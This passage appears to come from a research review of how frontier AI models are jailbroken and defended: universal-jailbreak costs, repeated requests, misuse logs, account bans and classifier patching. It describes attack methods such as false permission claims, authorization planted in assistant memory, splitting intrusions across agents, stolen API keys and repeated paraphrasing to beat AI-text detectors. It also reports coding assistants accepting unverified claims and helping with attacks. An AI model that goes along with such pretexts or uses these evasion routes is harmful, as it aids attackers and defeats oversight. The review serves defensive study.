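| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert had not tuned the combinations to either model. Random and expert attacks also tended to be strongest on the same models and domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten model-domain pairs. A developer without an expert tester could therefore use a random search to find where a model is weak, but not to measure how weak it is against an expert.

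None of the four models had a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. Grok 4.3, an earlier version, had ten, all from the expert's set. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did no better than its predecessor and in some cases worse. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, describes the $58 attack as working in every domain, but the technical results for biology contradict this.

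In its test, FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks in the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so by July the difference between companies had lasted at least one model generation. FAR.AI attributes the difference to more than a year of work on layered defenses at Anthropic and OpenAI. It argues that every weakness it found belongs to a class of attack that other companies already defend against.

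### What the dollar figures measure

The researchers calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what they spent on each model's random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies total spending of about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A second estimate in *AI Security Leaderboard* is for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak but wants to be sure it is reliable. The attacker tries each combination on eight requests and runs the promising ones on 103, the number needed to confirm a 75% success rate with reasonable confidence. The cost is roughly the price of a query times the number of queries per combination times the number of combinations tried, with a correction for near-duplicates. For comparison, the researchers also estimated the cost for an attacker who skips the eight-request screening.

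| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5, no screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

These figures are higher than the headline ones, and they change the order of the domains. Cyberattacks were Grok 4.5's weakest domain by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of the four by the second method. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried, so it is more reliable than any particular price.

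The researchers calculated the figure of more than $14,000 differently, because those searches found no universal jailbreak. They used the rule of three, a common statistical rule by which zero successes in n trials are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 3/n. They therefore calculated the cost as if the pool held about three working combinations. This gave $14,200 for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, including Grok 4.5 in biology. Because the figure reflects the size of the test, it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

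By the same rule, zero successes in 1,000 random combinations are compatible with a true success rate as high as about 0.3%, so the random search could have missed up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks in a space of 100 million combinations. At that rate, an attacker would still have to try several hundred combinations on average to find one, and might lose the account first.

The automated judge probably undercounted universal jailbreaks. It counted an answer as harmful only if three automatic scores agreed. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of the requests to score 75%. The misses must have been uneven, since hundreds of jailbreaks still counted as universal for Grok 4.5, but some that worked on 80% or 90% of requests may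 have scored below 75%.

FAR.AI's test used fixed prompts and scripted follow-up questions, and left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses. The researchers consider such attacks more effective against the best-defended models but too expensive to run at this scale. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. The prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct, only whether they were specific and relevant enough for an expert to check.

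Most of these caveats don't affect the results for the weakest models, since a harder test could only have found more jailbreaks. Those results also matter to people who use other models, because an attacker whom Claude refuses can go to a competitor. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain, and a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged.

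Strong safeguards on one company's model are still useful if that model is the most capable, but only until a poorly guarded model catches up. The UK AI Security Institute argues that they can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes widely available at low cost, giving governments and others time to prepare.

### Repeating a request to a guarded model

The leaderboard tests also included the simplest attack, plain repetition. The researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times without any jailbreak, to imitate someone who keeps asking the same question. This gives an ASR@10 for repetition alone on current commercial models.

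Claude Fable 5 answered none of the 360 requests. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered one (0.3%), and Grok 4.5 answered 15 (4.2%), seven of which were about radiological or nuclear weapons. All the answered requests were technical ones, which don't state a harmful purpose. Small open models did much worse under plain repetition in *Depth, Not Breadth*, although those tests allowed ten times as many attempts. Ten attempts are too few to reveal requests that succeed about once in a thousand tries. The researchers also did not vary the wording, although doing so helped attackers most in the laboratory.

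The same test recorded how often each company's system blocked a request before the model had generated anything:

| Domain | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 81–100% | 97–100% | 81–83% |
| Cyberattacks | 100% | 81–94% | 0% | 0% |
| Chemical | 100% | 0–3% | 0–3% | 39% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 3–20% | 0% | 3–8% |
| Explosives | 100% | 6–11% | 0% | 0% |

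Where there are two figures, they are for the technical and the openly harmful requests. All four systems blocked most of the biological requests, and biology was the only domain in which no model had a universal jailbreak. This fits the Institute's finding that biological misuse is among the best-defended areas, and it suggests that screening outside the model accounts for much of the resistance to jailbreaks. Screening can't be the only explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol blocked few requests about chemical weapons or explosives at this stage and still resisted every jailbreak. Its refusal training or later checks must have stopped those jailbreaks.

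The researchers also noticed that the blocking was partly random, so a system could block a request on one try and pass it to the model on the next. An attacker who resends a prompt may therefore get a new decision from the screening as well as from the model, which makes the screening less effective against resending than a separate classifier with a fixed verdict would be.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models. In December 2026 it listed 54 models by how often single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks got them to help with chemical or biological weapons. For chemical weapons, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the chance against Gemini 4 Neon was 6.2%.

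If every request were equally easy to break, the two chemical figures would rise to 76% and 99.7% after 100 independent attempts. The true figures are almost certainly lower, because some requests are harder to break than others. A developer who tested each request 100 times could publish ASR@1, ASR@10 and ASR@100 from the same data, and buyers could then see whether a low ASR@1 stays low with more attempts.

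### What a jailbroken model can still do

Getting past the safeguards is only useful to an attacker if the answers are good, and the disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tested greatly lowered Claude Opus 4's score. If drops that large were typical, a defender could count on them as a further layer of protection.

The losses in capability that jailbreaks cause seem to be shrinking. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models and measured how many multiple-choice questions the models still answered correctly. The questions came from five sets that test knowledge and reasoning in biology and related sciences. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards, and 19 of the 28 encoded the text.

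The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its score under a jailbreak. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering. Much of the difference came from coded requests, which Haiku 4.5 often failed to decode but the more capable models could usually read. With a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 did better on every set of questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without one.

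The loss in performance was larger on questions that need several steps of reasoning. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on the question set that depended most on reasoning and 12.0% on the set that depended most on recall. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a longer task as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. A jailbreak may therefore considerably impair the model's work on a whole project while barely affecting its answer to a factual question. Longer jailbreaks also tended to reduce performance more, but this hinders attackers only as long as the strongest safeguards require long jailbreaks.

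The Institute's automated attack is a counterexample. Zhu and colleagues ran it against Anthropic's classifiers, and it got 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology requests past them, depending on the model. It lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 2%. Versions of the attack that were better at evading the classifiers didn't lower scores any more than the others did. Some of the complicated codes also got past the classifiers more than half the time, but they lowered the models' scores by about a third. Most of the other jailbreaks rarely got through.

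These results may slightly overstate how well an attacker would do. For each jailbreak and set of questions, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and reported the best result. They could identify it because they knew the correct answers, but a novice asking about pathogens wouldn't know them. An attacker could get around this by practicing on harmless textbook questions, though no single way of asking was best for more than a fifth of the jailbreaks.

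The study tested only Anthropic's models and used harmless questions, so its findings extend to weapons only if jailbroken models lose about as much performance on harmful questions as on harmless ones. Zhu and colleagues' advice is still sound. They recommend that developers not assume a jailbreak makes a model less dangerous unless they have measured the performance loss for that model, attack and task.

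## Records from real use: misuse, rewriting tools and account bans

Prompt logs left behind by suspected attackers suggest that they often get a model's help just by asking. Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, collected the logs from computers on which the suspects had run AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports that the logs contained no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Most of the time, the user claimed to have permission for the work and the model went ahead. This happened across models and platforms.

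### Claims of permission

One set of logs came from a bulk-email operator with a database of tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that many of the recipients had never signed up and that the messages came close to phishing. The operator disputed the law, and the model conceded a general point but kept its main objection. When the operator then claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of their own site, the model accepted this without evidence and withdrew the objection. It also made up an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies.

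Several novices told the model that they were hunting for "bug bounties", which companies pay to people who report security flaws. The model often asked for proof that the target had agreed to testing, but in some cases it continued after the user just said "bug bounty" again.

A Brazilian Portuguese-speaking operator got different treatment from one session to the next. The model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorization, and declined to build a page for stealing passwords. In other sessions, the operator only had to claim to own the site for the model to attack it. This resembles the random safety decisions in the best-of-N experiments, but the operator asked for different things each time, so the logs don't measure how often repeating a request works.

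Some users avoided arguing with the model. A Russian-speaking fraudster stored a claim of authorization in the assistant's long-term memory, so it applied to every later session. The makers of another toolkit divided intrusions into tasks for more than a dozen AI agents, so that no single task resembled a complete attack. Talos found little or no sign that any safeguard reacted, and users who are never refused have no reason to resample.

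When a model kept refusing, the user could switch to another. A Spanish-speaking operator spent a long time trying to persuade one model to look for weaknesses in apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The operator then turned to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the resulting attack took a database with more than 1,300 users.

Biasini concludes that the safeguards gave little protection. The evidence supports this for computer attacks, but the conclusion may not extend to other kinds of harm. Companies hire people to break into their systems, so a claim of permission is often true. Talos also found logs from someone who appeared to be a legitimate researcher, with a list of authorized targets and more than 40 documented findings. A model that rejected every claim of permission would also have refused to help that person. Far fewer people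 have a good reason to ask for help with a nerve agent, so a developer can be much stricter about those requests.

It is also unclear how many of these claims count as jailbreaks. In flyingpenguin's *Mark of the Prompt*, a security commentator objects that a 2026 Google report called a pretext a jailbreak without showing that Gemini refuses the same request when the pretext is missing. An earlier Google case partly meets this objection. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, describes an attacker who was refused, reworded the request under a pretext, got help, and kept using the pretext for weeks. But one refusal followed by one success doesn't prove that the pretext made the difference, because the original wording might also have worked on a second try. Researchers would have to send both versions many times to find out.

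### Automated searches outside the laboratory

In the AI companies' own reports, attackers met more resistance. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that the company banned accounts it linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups, whose members had used ChatGPT to develop malware. According to IT Brew (2025), OpenAI said its models had refused the clearly malicious requests. In an Iranian case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller pieces across several sessions. These accounts are compatible with the Talos logs, since refusal training can stop most requests that look harmful and still let through those that don't.

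Some attackers revise their prompts after a refusal. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) draws on logs from the server of someone who attacked organizations linked to the Mexican government. The logs contain jailbreak attempts and a series of revised prompts to Claude, and the campaign collected about 150 gigabytes of sensitive data.

Several Chinese AI developers have used Claude's answers to train their own models without permission. They particularly want the reasoning Claude produces before it answers, which Anthropic tries to keep hidden. In the closest match to a laboratory search, one developer sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting this reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the developer used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

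FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks also began with a large round to find candidates, then made further use of those that worked. The developer, however, wanted training data rather than dangerous instructions. It could justify a long search, even one with 12,000 failures, because a technique that works can produce millions of useful transcripts. Someone who wants a single harmful answer has much less to gain from each success.

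Google has also seen large campaigns of this kind. Android Authority reports that one used more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy Gemini. Google (2026) says such attempts are frequent and attributes them to private companies around the world. It had not seen government-backed hacking groups directly attack the most advanced models.

People outside laboratories run automated searches against safeguards, and the clearest examples come from companies with a commercial motive. The criminals in the Talos logs mostly argued with the model, and Biasini does not describe anyone sending thousands of altered copies of one harmful request.

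### Who appears in the records

Field records contain only the attempts somebody noticed. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers Talos studied had accidentally exposed their logs online. Hackers that careless may be less likely to build elaborate attacks. Talos gives neither the number of logs nor a success rate, so its finding that simple claims "mostly" worked can't be turned into a percentage.

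Anthropic's selection probably has the opposite bias. The company warns that its cases are not typical misuse and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. A separate Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it includes only bans for which the company had enough detail. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Neither figure shows what share of attackers the companies caught, and a higher count could result from more misuse or better detection.

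The most successful attacks are the least likely to appear in records of real use, because a jailbreak that gets past both the model and its classifiers raises no flag. The provider may learn of it only from a tip or from the damage it does. A provider also sees only part of an operation that uses several companies' models, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out. The lack of best-of-N attacks in the Talos logs is therefore weak evidence that criminals don't use them, especially as those logs came from coding tools rather than programs written to send prompts in bulk.

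### Counting flags across attempts

A provider can respond to an attacker's whole series of attempts as well as to each request. It can set a rate limit, which caps the number of requests an account can send in a given period. It can also track how often its classifiers flag each account and ban those flagged too often. After its automated attack on commercial classifiers, the UK AI Security Institute recommended this kind of monitoring across many interactions.

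Suppose each attempt at a harmful request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and the provider flags half of the failures and bans an account at its fifth flag. An account would last about 10 attempts on average and have about a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer. An attacker would need about 100 accounts, making about 1,000 attempts in total, for a 63% chance of getting at least one. Without bans, the attacker could make all 1,000 attempts from one account overnight.

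For small chances of success, the number of accounts needed for a 63% chance is roughly

f/(pk)

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, f is the share of failures that the provider flags, and k is the number of flags that leads to a ban. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Rule | Attempts per account | Accounts for a 63% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Half of failures flagged, ban at the fifth flag | 10 | 100 |
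| Only 5% of failures flagged | 100 | 10 |
| Ban at the first flag | 2 | 500 |
| Provider counts flags jointly for groups of 20 accounts | 0.5 | 2,000 |

The second row shows why a provider should record failed attempts even when the model refuses without help from a classifier. A refusal stops that attempt, but if the provider doesn't count it, the attacker can keep trying. The last row holds only if the provider can recognize that 20 accounts belong to the same person and close them together.

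Bans are much less effective against requests that easily get past a model's safeguards. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a single account has about a 63% chance of getting an answer before its fifth flag. Many users in the Talos logs got help after making a simple claim, and the provider might have had no flags to count for them.

A lower threshold for bans would also remove more innocent people. Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial. If they flagged innocent conversations at that rate, someone with 1,000 conversations a year would average one flag every two years. If those flags fell at random, about 170 in every million such users would get at least five within a year, or about 17,000 people on a service with 100 million such users.

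In reality, most flags would fall on people whose work resembles misuse. A security researcher with 1,000 conversations a year and a 1% flag rate would get 10 flags on average and have about a 97% chance of a ban. The provider could let old flags expire, but then an attacker could stop after the fourth flag and wait. If flags expired each month, that would allow about eight attempts per account per month indefinitely. Human review before a ban would protect more researchers, but it takes time, and the reviewer would have as much trouble as the model judging a claim of permission.

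### Accounts by the thousand

The bans in the example give real protection only if 100 accounts are hard to get, which they aren't for well-funded attackers. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's reasoning, and when Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. In the example, 5,000 accounts would allow about 50,000 attempts, enough for a 39% chance of success on a request that works on average once in 100,000 tries.

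Large pools of accounts also weaken rate limits. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, which would look normal for a single user. Alibaba's campaign was easier to rate-limit because it sent up to about 850 requests per account per day at its peak. Neither company was trying to get weapons instructions, but someone who was could spread their attempts across a similar pool.

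An attacker can also use other people's accounts. Programs connect to commercial models with API keys, which identify the paying customer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets that sell stolen access to models and have left victims with fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In one of Anthropic's cases, a French-speaking activist attacked European political organizations for a month using only stolen keys. The activist rotated the keys and mixed the malicious traffic with the owners' traffic. A provider that bans a stolen key at the fifth flag also cuts off the customer it was stolen from.

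Resellers cause a similar problem. Anthropic found one account that relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Flags on a shared account add up across everyone who uses it, so one person's attempts can end another's access. The provider also can't tell which customer made which attempt, and a banned customer can move to another reseller.

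Providers therefore try to find the organization behind a group of accounts. Anthropic looks for irregular activity and metadata associated with reselling networks, then tries to close all of the organization's accounts. In one case, infrastructure shared between accounts led it to a second group run by the same actor. It can also require users to verify their identity when it suspects resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* reports that the company learns of misuse from outside partners and public sources as well as from its own detection tools. The outside sources help it find attackers whose requests never trigger a flag.

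Operators can regain access even after a ban that covers their whole organization. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to shut down the relays, but the operator regained access within days. OpenAI also described an influence operation, probably of Russian origin, that returned after OpenAI had disrupted it.

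The same platform had used a service that keeps no record of its customers' prompts. Companies have good reason to want this, since their prompts may contain trade secrets or medical records. But a provider can't look for patterns across attempts it has no record of. Anthropic concludes that it needs to retain some data and verify institutions before it can safely offer its most advanced help with biology.

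A provider cannot monitor a model that runs on the attacker's own machine. An independent consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, but the platform ran on local models. Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's access to Claude but had no effect on the finished platform. Someone who runs a model locally can repeat a request many times without being flagged or losing an account, and can choose a model that was never trained to refuse.

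Driving attackers to other models can still reduce harm if those models are less capable. In another biology case, a researcher planned experiments to adapt a dangerous bird flu virus to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers protected its stronger models from such requests, and the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic estimates that these gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, wanted to copy the computer-attack skills of American models. It gave up on Claude Fable and continued its campaign with Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

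### Essays rewritten out of sight

Account bans depend on the defender seeing the failed attempts, and a student who rewrites an essay doesn't send those to the university.

Suppose a student runs an AI-written essay through a paraphraser many times, and each new version has an independent 10% chance of passing a detector. After 50 versions, the chance that at least one has passed is more than 99%. If the student ran the paraphraser and an open detector on a laptop, nobody else saw the other versions. The university receives only one essay, so it can't count the failures. Its own detector may still catch the essay, because a text that passes one detector can fail another, but it tests only the version the student selected.

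If the student uses an online service instead, the company that runs it sees the drafts but may not want to intervene. Companies that sell humanizers, such as the makers of the 11 tools that Wang and colleagues tested, would lose their business if they banned customers for evading detectors.

A general chatbot's provider has more reason to care, but little evidence to act on. Asking for a text to sound more natural is a normal editing request, and a person may make it ten times about their own cover letter. Context can reveal a deceptive purpose. Anthropic found that people running covert influence campaigns had asked Claude to remove signs of automated writing. One of them produced pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic and told the model to avoid its usual formatting so that the news wouldn't read as AI-generated. The same account produced the campaign's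 staff contracts and forged government documents, but Anthropic first identified the operation through a tip from outside investigators. A student's account might contain only an essay, and an outside tip about it is unlikely.

The operator of an online detector is better placed to notice repetition. If one account submits 50 versions of the same essay and the AI score keeps falling, the operator could stop returning scores or keep the versions to compare with whatever the student hands in. These measures would work only if people can't run the detector themselves and the student doesn't spread the checks over several accounts. They would also catch some honest students, because someone who wrote every word but fears a false accusation and rechecks the essay after each revision would leave much the same record.

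## Trials of patching: fixing failures one at a time

When a provider bans someone for jailbreaking its model, the jailbreak still works for everyone else. To stop it, the developer has to patch the safeguard. The quickest patch is to block the exact prompt that worked. A broader one is to retrain a classifier, or the model itself, on many variants of that prompt. The most ambitious is to redesign the safeguard to cover the whole class of attacks the prompt belongs to.

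### What a patch is worth

Suppose an attacker succeeds once in 100 attempts on average, and each patch removes a share c of whatever still works. After m patches, the chance of success per attempt is 0.01·(1 − c)^m, and the expected number of attempts until the first success is

100/(1 − c)^m

Fifty patches with c = 2% raise this number from 100 to about 275. One patch with c = 90% raises it to 1,000, and a developer would need 114 of the smaller patches to achieve the same increase. A patch's value therefore depends on how far it generalizes beyond the failure that prompted it.

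The table also shows how many accounts an attacker would need for a 63% chance of success if the provider flags half of all failures and bans an account at its fifth flag.

| Patches | Expected attempts | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 |
| Fifty with c = 2% | 275 | 27 |
| One with c = 90% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Two with c = 90% | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Blocking one exact prompt has a c close to zero, because even a short request can be worded in an enormous number of ways. FAR.AI's random search cost an average of $58 per universal jailbreak found on Grok 4.5. A patch with c = 2% would raise that to about $59, and one with c = 90% would raise it to $580.

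Attackers also invent new techniques while the developer is patching. Suppose these add 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success every month, and the developer releases one patch a month. The chance settles where each patch removes as much as the attackers add, which is 0.05 points divided by c. That is 2.5% if c = 2%, worse than the 1% at the start, and about 0.056%, or one attempt in 1,800, if c = 90%.

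The difficulty is in measuring c, because the answer depends on which attacks the tester tries after the patch.

### Retraining on variants of one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports the best results for patching. The researchers tested whether a developer that has seen one example of a jailbreak can block others of the same kind. They used six published attack strategies against GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind an input classifier. All three models are now out of date. For each strategy, another language model made 1,000 attempts to imitate the example with different harmful requests. The researchers retrained the classifier on these imitations and on ordinary user questions, then tested it on requests it had not seen.

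After one example of each strategy, retraining cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for variants missing from the training data. If a patch in the simple model had a c of 93.6%, the expected number of attempts would rise from 100 to about 1,560.

Most of this benefit came from the imitations. When the researchers retrained the classifier only on repeated copies of the original examples, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, counting both familiar and unfamiliar variants. With the full set of imitations, about 1.3% succeeded. The quality of the imitations mattered less than their number, though replacing the weakest imitating model with the strongest still cut the remaining successes by about 40%.

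Peng and colleagues also tried a method closer to the old virus signatures. A language model wrote text patterns, and a filter blocked any prompt that matched one. This reduced the attacks' success rate more than 15-fold for strategies already observed, but did much worse on the unfamiliar variants.

Retraining the classifier barely increased refusals of ordinary questions. The test somewhat favored the classifier, though, because its questions came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations as the training questions. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may simply have adapted to that collection.

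A more important limitation is that the researchers chose the unfamiliar variants in advance. Nobody studied the patched classifier to find what it still missed, as a real attacker would. The method also requires the developer to notice the first jailbreak. The experiment assumed that a later check could identify harmful answers, even if it was too slow to block them. That is enough if an attacker needs many answers over several weeks, but the patch comes too late if a single answer can do great harm.

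### Redesigning the classifier

Anthropic's second generation of classifiers is the best-documented redesign. In further tests of the first generation, Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of failure. In one, attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through harmless text and had the model reassemble them. In the other, they got the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so well that nobody could interpret it without the request. The older system used separate classifiers for the request and the answer, and neither classifier processed both.

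The researchers had one classifier read the request and the answer together as the model wrote the answer, rather than collecting examples of each disguise and retraining both classifiers. This "exchange classifier" needed no special training because their ordinary input classifier could already do this.

The researchers then paid people to attack this system and two cheaper successors, and counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

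| System | Computing, relative to the old system | High-risk jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier halved the rate at which people found high-risk jailbreaks, but they found so few that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three new systems together. Testers found 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts on these systems, less than half the old rate, and such a gap would arise by chance only about one time in twenty. The comparison is still imperfect because the questions, payments and guarded models changed between rounds.

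The main obstacle to using the exchange classifier was that it needed 50% more computing than the old system. The final system avoids most of this extra computing with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces as it writes. The probe checks all conversations with almost no added computing and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. This combination did better than two separate classifiers, apparently because a probe and a classifier tend to make different mistakes.

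Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. The one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find, and no jailbreak got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The previous version used two classifiers in sequence, and testers in its bounty program also found no universal jailbreak that drew answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Expert testers outside the program later found universal jailbreaks for that version, though doing so took substantial effort and automated tools.

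In the simple model's terms, the redesign had a c of roughly 50% to 75%, well below the 93.6% in *Rapid Response*, even though it addressed a more general weakness. The difference probably has more to do with the attackers than with the patches. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to find whatever still worked, while Peng and colleagues tested a fixed list of attacks.

### Attackers who adapt to the defense

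The strongest evidence against trusting fixed tests comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations. They attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some of the defenses were for jailbreaks and others were for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page. For each defense, the researchers chose an automated attack that seemed likely to work and tuned it to that defense. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants.

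Most of the defenses failed more than 90% of the time. Two of them, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, try to keep a model focused on the user's request. Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defenses, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Contest participants found another 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

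Defenses that trained the model on known attacks did no better. The attack success rate against one of them, MetaSecAlign, rose from 2% on a fixed test to 96%. Circuit breaking had withstood attacks on about half of the requests in the best-of-N experiment of Hughes and colleagues, but here it failed on every request. The search also got past classifiers separate from the model, three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. Many of the successful inputs read like routine office instructions, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also have blocked a lot of ordinary text.

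Nasr and colleagues compare this to earlier research on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of manipulated images gave little lasting protection. Classifiers became meaningfully robust only when training generated new attacks against the current model at every step, and even then only against the kinds of attack used in training.

A defense that stops 99% of a fixed list of attacks can therefore have a c near zero against an attacker who adapts to it. The defenses that add instructions to the prompt made no measurable difference to which kinds of attack succeeded.

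However, the study did not measure how much harder the defenses made an attack. The researchers gave their attackers a large computing budget because they held that a defense should not depend on the attacker running out of money. The search against the filters also received each filter's confidence score, which a commercial service would not normally reveal. A defense that raised the expected number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 would still have failed this test if the search could make 10,000 attempts, even though that would be a considerable improvement for a service that bans accounts. The defenders also had no chance to respond to the successful attacks, whereas a developer using rapid response would have generated variants of them and retrained.

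### A patch that missed its target

A patch can look general and still fail on the attack it was meant to stop. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues built a program to undo the random surface changes made by a best-of-N attack before a classifier read the request. It put all letters in the same case, standardized special characters and removed extra spaces. If it had turned 100 altered copies of a request into the same text, 99 of the attempts would have been useless against a classifier that always gives the same text the same verdict.

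The program merged none of the 100 copies of each request, because the attack also scrambled words and altered characters in ways that the program did not reverse. With both the program and a classifier in place, at least one copy reached the model for 93 of the 100 requests.

The protection also shrank as attempts accumulated. On a single attempt, the program and classifier together reduced the success rate to 56% of its undefended level. Over 100 attempts, they reduced the share of requests that broke only to 88% of its undefended level. A developer who measured c from single attempts would therefore have overestimated the patch's protection against a persistent attacker.

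Cleaning text works when it restores the original exactly, as when Shill and Nandi removed invisible characters before running an AI-text detector. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to count how many variants their cleaning merges instead of assuming it works.

### Continuous attack and retraining

If patches fail because attackers adapt, a developer can repeatedly retrain the safeguard against an automated attacker that also adapts. Several groups tried this in 2026.

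In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an attack program that collects disguises from public sources, recombines them and keeps those that work. An input classifier then trains on whatever currently gets past it. As the library grew from 50 disguises to 200, the success rate of attack families excluded from training fell from 54% to 26%. Continued training on just the original 50 disguises lowered it only to 49%, so most of the improvement came from adding new disguises rather than from extra training.

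The drop from 54% to 26% is a relative reduction (c) of about 52% on unfamiliar attacks, similar to the lower estimate for Anthropic's redesign. It required a library four times as large. Attacks from the 150-disguise stage succeeded 84% of the time against the classifier from the 50-disguise stage, so a company that trained such a classifier once and never updated it would soon have an outdated safeguard.

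In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) alternated between training an attacking model and a defending model. The defender was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, so the results show more about the method than about current products. The table gives the attack success rate on four sets of harmful prompts before and after training.

| Collection | Before | After | Reduction |
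|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 4.7% | 75% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 21.2% | 75% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 1.7% | 93% |
| Do-Anything-Now | 39.3% | 24.0% | 39% |

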